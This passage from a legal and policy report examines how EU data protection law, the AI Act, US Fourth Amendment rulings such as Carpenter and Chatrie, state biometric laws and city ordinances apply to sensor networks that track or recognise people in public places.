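The member states did not accept the change. Cyprus, then chairing the Council of the EU, circulated a draft dated 20 February 2026 that deleted the new definition, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The draft also deleted a power for the Commission to decide by a separate act when coded data stops being personal. On 21 October 2026, under Ireland's chairmanship, the governments agreed their negotiating position, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the existing definition and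 adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Council now has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, where the industry and civil liberties committees are jointly responsible for the proposal. Until they agree, the 2018 definition and the Court's case law apply.

Much will therefore depend on the Board's guidance, which is still being updated to reflect the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The Board published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, eight months before the ruling, and was still working on the final version in February 2026. The Council's February draft would also have had the Board provide criteria for when coded data stops being personal for a particular holder. On anonymisation, regulators have long relied on a 2014 opinion by the Board's predecessor, which the Board has been preparing to replace. The opinion's three tests are whether anyone could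 single out a person in the data, link two records about the same person, or infer something about them. Unnamed phone tracks usually fail the first test, since a few known times and places are enough to pick out most people.

### New purposes and impact assessments

An organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. If a junction camera records video to time a crossing, using the video to count near misses would probably be compatible, but using it to list the people who attend a mosque would not.

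The GDPR makes it easier to reuse personal data for statistics and scientific research, because it treats these uses as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation takes appropriate safeguards. This allows a city to turn old video into footfall figures, but not to use those figures to make decisions about the individuals in the video.

Purpose limitation would have slowed San Diego's change of purpose but might not have stopped it. A member state can pass a law that allows incompatible uses where they are necessary and proportionate for public security or investigating crime, and a separate directive governs what the police do with the data afterwards. The main difference is that the police would have needed a basis in law to get the data.

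The GDPR also requires a *data protection impact assessment* before an organisation starts any data processing likely to put people at high risk, including large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public. The assessment must describe the system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If the risk stays high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it begins. It does not have to publish the assessment or present it to the public, whereas San Diego's ordinance requires presentations in nine council districts.

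The duty to assess applies only to personal data, so a city that decides its lidar data is anonymous may never carry out the assessment that would test that decision. The simplest remedy is for the city to assess every sensor network in public places, whether or not it considers the data personal. The assessment can then check the supplier's claim of anonymity and consider what an installed device could record after a software update.

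### When a walk becomes biometric data

The GDPR gives stricter protection to *biometric data*. This is personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Ordinary video of a person walking isn't biometric data, but an embedding that software calculates from the video to recognise that person's gait probably is, because walking is a behavioural characteristic and calculating the embedding is specific technical processing.

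Using biometric data to identify someone uniquely is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law that serves a substantial public interest. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board took the view that recognising an unnamed visitor counts as unique identification. A shop that sorts customers by age and gender to choose advertisements does not fall under the ban, provided that it makes no biometric templates. The ban does apply if the shop keeps a template to notice when the same customer comes back or enters another area. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but they make it hard to argue that a system is harmless because it never learns a name.

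The definition has awkward results for some of the sensors described earlier:

- **Lidar and depth cameras.** These did best at recognising people on a later visit, so an operator who uses them to spot returning visitors is probably processing biometric data, even though the sensors produce no photographs.
- **WiFi.** Current systems recognise people from WiFi only within a visit, so a stored signature may not "allow" unique identification once the visit ends.
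- **Clothing.** A coat is not a bodily characteristic. A system that matched only clothes would escape the stricter rules but would still be processing personal data if the people were identifiable. Most recognition software learns from the whole image, so an operator can't easily show that its embeddings leave out build and posture.

Better software could change the legal status of WiFi signatures even if the recordings stay the same. A year of feedback reports that an operator stores today could become biometric data once someone trains a model that recognizes people across visits.

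### Remote biometric identification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems rather than data. It defines *remote biometric identification* as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Act treats *verification* separately, such as when a passport gate checks one traveller against one document. It covers more than face recognition, since its preamble lists body shape, gait, posture, voice and heart rate among the features that remote identification systems can use.

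Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned the police from using these systems in real time in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for one of three aims:

1. to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
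3. to locate or identify a suspect in a serious crime on a fixed list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, so they could not, for example, run gait recognition at every junction to identify everyone who passes.

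### Uses outside the ban

The ban depends on identification, so it does not cover software that only follows people. If a European city installed the Chattanooga system, the ban would not apply because the system has no reference database. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that recognizes people without knowing their names. A gallery of last week's embeddings looks like a reference database, but a match with "visitor 4,071" arguably does not establish anybody's identity. If courts accepted this argument, the police could follow an unnamed protester from junction to junction in real time and then arrest them. The Board's approach to video devices supports the opposite reading, and a court would have good reason to apply it here, since the ban would otherwise be easy to evade.

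The ban also doesn't cover private use, and offices are usually outside it anyway because they aren't open to the public. But the GDPR's rule on biometric data still applies to places like shopping centres, where passers-by rarely give explicit consent. Spain's regulator used the GDPR against the supermarket chain Mercadona, which paid about €2.5 million in 2021 over a face recognition system meant to detect people whom courts had barred from its shops. Data protection law therefore restricts shops, offices and landlords more than the ban does.

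The ban also doesn't cover later analysis. "Real time" includes short delays, so the police can't evade the rule by waiting a few minutes, but searching yesterday's video is *post* remote biometric identification under the Act. Police will need approval from a court or an independent authority to look for a suspect this way, either in advance or within 48 hours. They won't need approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. The Act also forbids untargeted searches with no connection to an offence. In principle, police could therefore search a few minutes of video from a known crime scene, which is the strongest case for police use, but not a month of everybody's movements.

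The Act exempts systems that governments use solely for national security, the purpose for which London's police first received the congestion-charge records in bulk.

Software that searches by clothing, as Veritone's does, is probably outside the definition if it really ignores the body. The Act also doesn't ban inferring gender from a lidar outline. It bans systems that use biometric data to deduce race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, but not gender.

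### When the high-risk duties begin

Remote biometric identification that the Act permits is *high-risk*, whether the operator is a police force or a company. Suppliers have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before anyone acts on a match, two people must normally confirm it separately, which should help catch the false matches that long watchlists produce.

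These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The postponed duties include the rules on searching stored video, so until December 2027 police need approval under the Act for live searches but not for searches of recordings. National law and data protection law still apply to both.

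Systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A city that buys counting cameras now and adds recognition through a software update in 2028 would probably be making a significant change. If it instead installed recognition in 2027 and didn't change it, it would have until August 2030 to comply.

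## United States rules on aggregated surveillance

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, so a city that collects sensor data rarely has to determine whether the data identifies anyone. The main limit on the police is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has treated an intrusion as a search if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The police usually need a warrant for a search, which a judge issues based on evidence. If looking at sensor records isn't a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't require an officer to have any reason for doing it.

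### The mosaic argument

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin using a hidden radio beeper. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. By the same reasoning, a reading from a street sensor is not a search, no matter how many are collected.

The *mosaic argument* is that collecting many observations of a person can be a search even if no single observation is. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted it in 2010, in a case where police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. A stranger might see one of the driver's trips, but nobody sees them all, and together they show habits that no single trip does. For example, visiting a clinic every Tuesday for three months reveals much more than visiting once. The uniqueness studies of phone and card records support the argument.

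The Supreme Court decided that case, *United States v. Jones*, in 2012 on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed by attaching a tracker to the car. But in separate opinions, five justices agreed that long-term tracking invades privacy even without a trespass.

The main objection to a test based on the total amount of tracking is that nobody can say where the line falls. If six hours is allowed without a warrant, an officer might ask for the morning's tracking, wait half an hour, and then ask for the afternoon's. State and federal investigators might each claim six hours. Officers also have to know before they look whether they need a warrant, and that is hard when the answer depends on the total.

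### Sensors that register activity at home

Courts have found it easier to protect homes. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house from across the street and found that part of it was unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the image was crude. The agents had used a device that the public did not generally use, and had learned something about the inside of a home that they would once have had to enter to find out.

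*Kyllo* probably covers police use of WiFi sensing to find out whether somebody is at home, which LeakyBeam showed is possible from 20 metres away. But the ruling concerns devices that are not in general public use. WiFi receivers are already everywhere, so the protection could shrink if software that detects breathing also became common.

A residents' group in Naperville, Illinois, relied on *Kyllo* to challenge the city's electricity meters. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit agreed that collecting readings every 15 minutes was a search. It rejected the argument that residents had given up their privacy by sharing the data, because the city itself collected the data and residents could not realistically go without electricity. But it held that the search was reasonable without a warrant because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone.

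The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings every minute or made them easily available to the police. The system's lawfulness therefore depends partly on its original purpose. A change of purpose like San Diego's could make a reasonable search unreasonable, at least for sensors that detect activity inside homes.

### Phone records and the Baltimore aircraft

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) came closest to making the mosaic argument law. Police had obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had used, which gave an average of 101 locations a day. The Supreme Court held that getting seven days or more of such records is a search, because people reasonably expect the government not to have a record of all their movements. The Court did not decide whether getting records for a shorter period is a search, and it said it was not questioning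 ordinary tools such as security cameras.

For six months in 2020, Baltimore ran an aerial surveillance programme whose aircraft photographed about 90% of the city every second for up to 12 hours a day. A contractor kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a dot, and every track broke when the flights stopped at night. The city argued that it therefore could not follow anyone for long or learn who they were.

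In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three neighbouring states, rejected this argument by eight votes to seven and held that looking at the data was a search. The majority reasoned that people's movements are so distinctive and habitual that a few known points are almost always enough to identify someone. Analysts could see where a dot was at the start and end of the day, and could check it against street cameras and plate readers.

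The majority was right that a dot can be linked to a named person, but "almost always" overstates the evidence, since even the AI agents in the Swiss test failed to identify most people. The ruling is easier to defend on the ground that the police already held records suitable for identifying people. They had cameras and plate readers in the same streets, so combining sensors was part of the programme.

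The dissenters, led by Judge Harvie Wilkinson, objected that the court was stopping a violent city from trying something new. By then the flights had ended and the city had cancelled the contract, so the case was mostly about the data the police had kept.

### Two hours of phone location

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), considered a much shorter location record. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to list the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first supplied the locations of 19 unnamed users within 150 metres of the credit union. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

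The Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, so it was more precise than the records in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. Kagan replied that two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that whether the Fourth Amendment applies has never depended on how much the police find. Officers had also chosen those two hours, with hindsight, from a comprehensive record.

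*Chatrie* answers the objection about where to draw the line, but only for phone locations. It does so by dropping the question of how much data is too much, so it is not really a mosaic ruling. For other kinds of record, judges still have to decide when many separate observations add up to a search.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends on whether each of its three steps was specific enough and supported by enough evidence. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the last two steps failed, because officers chose whom to look at more closely without going back to a judge. The Fourth Circuit must now decide, and Mealey's reported in October that it had scheduled a hearing (*4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). Chatrie himself will probably not benefit. NC Criminal Law's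 *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that courts will allow the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined parts of it. He relied on the *third-party doctrine*, the rule that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of records people voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. Chatrie had switched Location History on, and most Google users do without it. Alito also thought the case pointless, because since July 2025 Google has kept Location History data on users' phones and can no longer comply with such warrants.

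The dissent's comparison with bank records is its hardest point to answer. The Fourth Amendment still does not require police to get a warrant for card payment records, although a few payments are usually enough to single someone out. Kagan distinguishes phone locations as more revealing and harder to avoid sharing, but this is a difference of degree, and the distinction will get harder to maintain as payments become more detailed and cash rarer.

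### Sensors that a city owns

The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* reports that some legal scholars expect *Chatrie* to affect plate readers. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* stresses that the Court never mentioned them. Both points are fair, and the Court's reasoning can be used to argue for or against limits on street sensors generally.

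A city that stores sensor data for weeks gives the police the same power to search past movements that troubled the Court. They need not choose a suspect in advance, and the city still holds weeks of data even if they request only two hours. The third-party doctrine also does not apply, as in Naperville, because pedestrians do not hand lidar data to a business.

However, Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because police there had followed a car on public roads, whereas a phone goes into homes and hospitals. A junction sensor covers only the street. Kagan also compared Location History to a personal journal that users consult and edit, and nobody uses a city's position records that way. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would protect the data only because it was Chatrie's property. Under that approach, a pedestrian would have no claim to the city's records.

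The case for requiring a warrant is therefore weak for two hours of data from one junction, and fairly strong for a network that can follow people from their front doors over several weeks. The Baltimore ruling is the best precedent for requiring a warrant for such a network, but it binds only federal courts in the Fourth Circuit. Better recognition software would strengthen the case even if the city installed no new sensors, because it would link visits that now seem to be by different people into one person's record.

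### Rulings on plate-reader networks

Of the technologies courts have examined in detail, license plate readers are the closest to a network of fixed sensors. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), two drivers challenged Norfolk's 176 Flock cameras in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The cameras had photographed one driver's car about 475 times in four and a half months and the other's about 325 times. The judge held that the drivers could sue over the data collection even though the police had never looked either of them up.

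The plaintiffs lost on the main question. Norfolk's 176 cameras stood in only 75 groups across 66 square miles, and on days with several sightings, full plate matches were on average 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart. Someone who takes 45 minutes to drive three miles has usually stopped on the way, and the cameras do not show where. The judge thought plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

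In *United States v. Sturdivant*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio let prosecutors use plate-reader evidence but called the question "close and difficult". The court compared the case with earlier ones in which police had often found only two or three images, or about two dozen over ten weeks, according to a passage quoted in *N.D.Ohio*, a post on a legal blog.

The first recent ruling the other way came in October 2026. A sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, searched Flock for a passing car and received more than 50 sightings from one month, across several states. According to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026), the deputy entered "traffic violation" as a reason but knew only that the car had a California plate. Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. She said people expect a friend to mention having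 seen them near a shop, but not a stranger to hand them a month's log of their journeys. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026).

In late November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, quotes Lewis as saying that the database gives only "a snapshot" of a car at one moment and that courts must not speculate about what Flock may do later. A federal judge in California had also found in September that searching the database is not a search in the constitutional sense.

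| Record | Locations per person per day | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Phone masts, *Carpenter* | 101 on average | Search, for seven days or more |
| Baltimore aircraft | Up to one a second in daylight | Search |
| Google Location History, *Chatrie* | About 720 | Search, even for two hours |
| Norfolk plate readers | 2 to 3 | Not a search |
| Plate readers in the Oklahoma case | About 2 | Search |

The number of locations cannot explain these results. Two hours of Location History contains about 60 points, roughly as many as Norfolk's cameras collect on a driver in the three weeks that the city keeps the data. But phone data can also show people in private places, so Lewis has the better reading of *Chatrie*. Still, 50 sightings across several states are not a snapshot, and widely spaced sightings reveal more than many close together. The facts also differ, since Hill was judging a search of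 a multistate network and the Norfolk case involved one city's cameras.

These trial court rulings don't bind other courts, so the appeals matter more. The Norfolk drivers have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where the Baltimore ruling applies. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes a brief arguing that such systems pool sightings in linked databases. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that police can infer identities by combining the sightings with other data. In September, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in* (Bilyk, 2026) reported that the Seventh Circuit was about to hear a case about Illinois's license plate readers.

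These cases concern cars, which must display a plate number. Pedestrians don't have to display any identifier, so they may have a stronger claim to remain unidentified in the street. No American court appears to have ruled on a network that recognises people by gait.

### Private collectors and biometric laws

The Fourth Amendment does not apply to shops or landlords acting independently of the government. The strictest limits on them come from state biometric laws, most of which were written with fingerprints and faces in mind.

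Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that ran fingerprint payments in shops went bankrupt and customers worried about their data. A company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a *biometric identifier*, which the act defines as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The definition does not include gait or body shape, and the act expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour.

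A shopping centre in Illinois could therefore use lidar to recognise returning visitors by their walk, probably without asking anyone. If it recognised them by their faces without asking, each visitor could sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million. The act does not cover state or local government, or contractors working for it, so it does not restrict a city's use of sensors at a junction.

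| Law | Does it cover gait? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | No | Anyone whose data a company took |
| Texas, biometric identifier law | No, the list is much the same | State attorney general |
| Colorado, privacy act as amended in 2024 | Probably, as a behavioural characteristic | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, by name | State regulators, and individuals only after a data breach |
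| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Yes, by name | Attorney general and individuals |

Protection depends on what a law requires as well as how broadly it defines biometric data. California's definition includes gait patterns, but its law mostly gives people rights to be told about the data, have it deleted and limit its use. These rights help little if people don't know that a sensor has recognised them. Washington State treats biometric data as a kind of health data, generally requires consent and lets people sue. On paper, its law does the most to stop a shop from recognising people by how they walk.

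Illinois's biometric privacy act may not cover systems that recognise people without naming them. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the act did not cover numerical face signatures that Facebook created but could not use to identify anyone. An operator that stores face embeddings without names would surely cite that ruling. The comparison is weak if the operator uses the embeddings to recognise people who return, but a court would have to accept that distinction.

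### Limits on plate-reader data

Several states limit how long police may keep plate records. Since July 2025, Virginia has required police to delete them after 21 days, compared with the 30 days Norfolk used before, and has allowed sharing only within the state. The shorter period removes three sightings in ten but still leaves 40 to 60 for a driver like those in the Norfolk case. It does not affect data that an officer has already downloaded. New Hampshire requires deletion within three minutes unless the plate matches a list of wanted vehicles, so police have no track of other vehicles to search.

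*The Legal Landscape*, an anonymous page by campaigners against Flock, also lists 21-day limits in Maine, Connecticut and Washington. According to the page, Washington's law of March 2026 bans collection near clinics and places of worship and requires a warrant to search private plate databases. A ban on collecting in certain places is more reliable than a ban on certain uses, because enforcing it doesn't require guessing an officer's motives.

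Legal limits on sharing plate data have worked poorly where the software still allows the sharing. California has restricted sharing to its own public agencies for a decade, yet in 2025 its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for giving police in other states access to its data. Illinois barred the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement, but a state audit in 2025 found that Flock had given federal border agents access. The same year, a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras, including some in Illinois and Washington, for a woman who had reportedly ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff told reporters that her family feared for her life. Whatever the motive, the search ran without approval from anyone in Illinois or Washington, so those states, which allow abortion, could not review the request beforehand.

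### Approval before purchase

More than 20 cities and counties require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before an agency buys or uses it. Santa Clara County in California adopted the first such ordinance in 2016, and San Diego has a similar one.

Whether an ordinance covers ambient sensors depends on how it defines surveillance technology. Seattle's applies to technology "designed or primarily intended" for surveillance, so a department could treat a lidar unit meant for timing traffic lights as exempt. Oakland's covers any tool used to collect information that can be associated with a person, including thermal and location data. It also requires new approval when an agency uses existing equipment in a new way, so it should apply to a counting camera that gains a recognition feature.

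However, officials can only report what they understand. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) found that, in some notable cases, staff reporting under Seattle's ordinance had not realised that the technology they were describing relied on machine learning. A traffic engineer filling in the same form for a smart junction might describe it as a counter and leave out the embeddings it computes.

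Police have also got around local restrictions on face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New York's police must publish policies on their surveillance tools but need no approval to use them, and the city's inspectors found in 2022 that these policies relied heavily on generic wording.

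Nobody seems to have compared similar cities with and without an ordinance, so the evidence consists of cases like these. They suggest that approval rules are better at exposing a system than preventing it. In San Diego, the yearly vote had more effect than the first approval. Cities without a yearly vote can also cancel a contract, but usually only after someone finds out what the sensors are doing.
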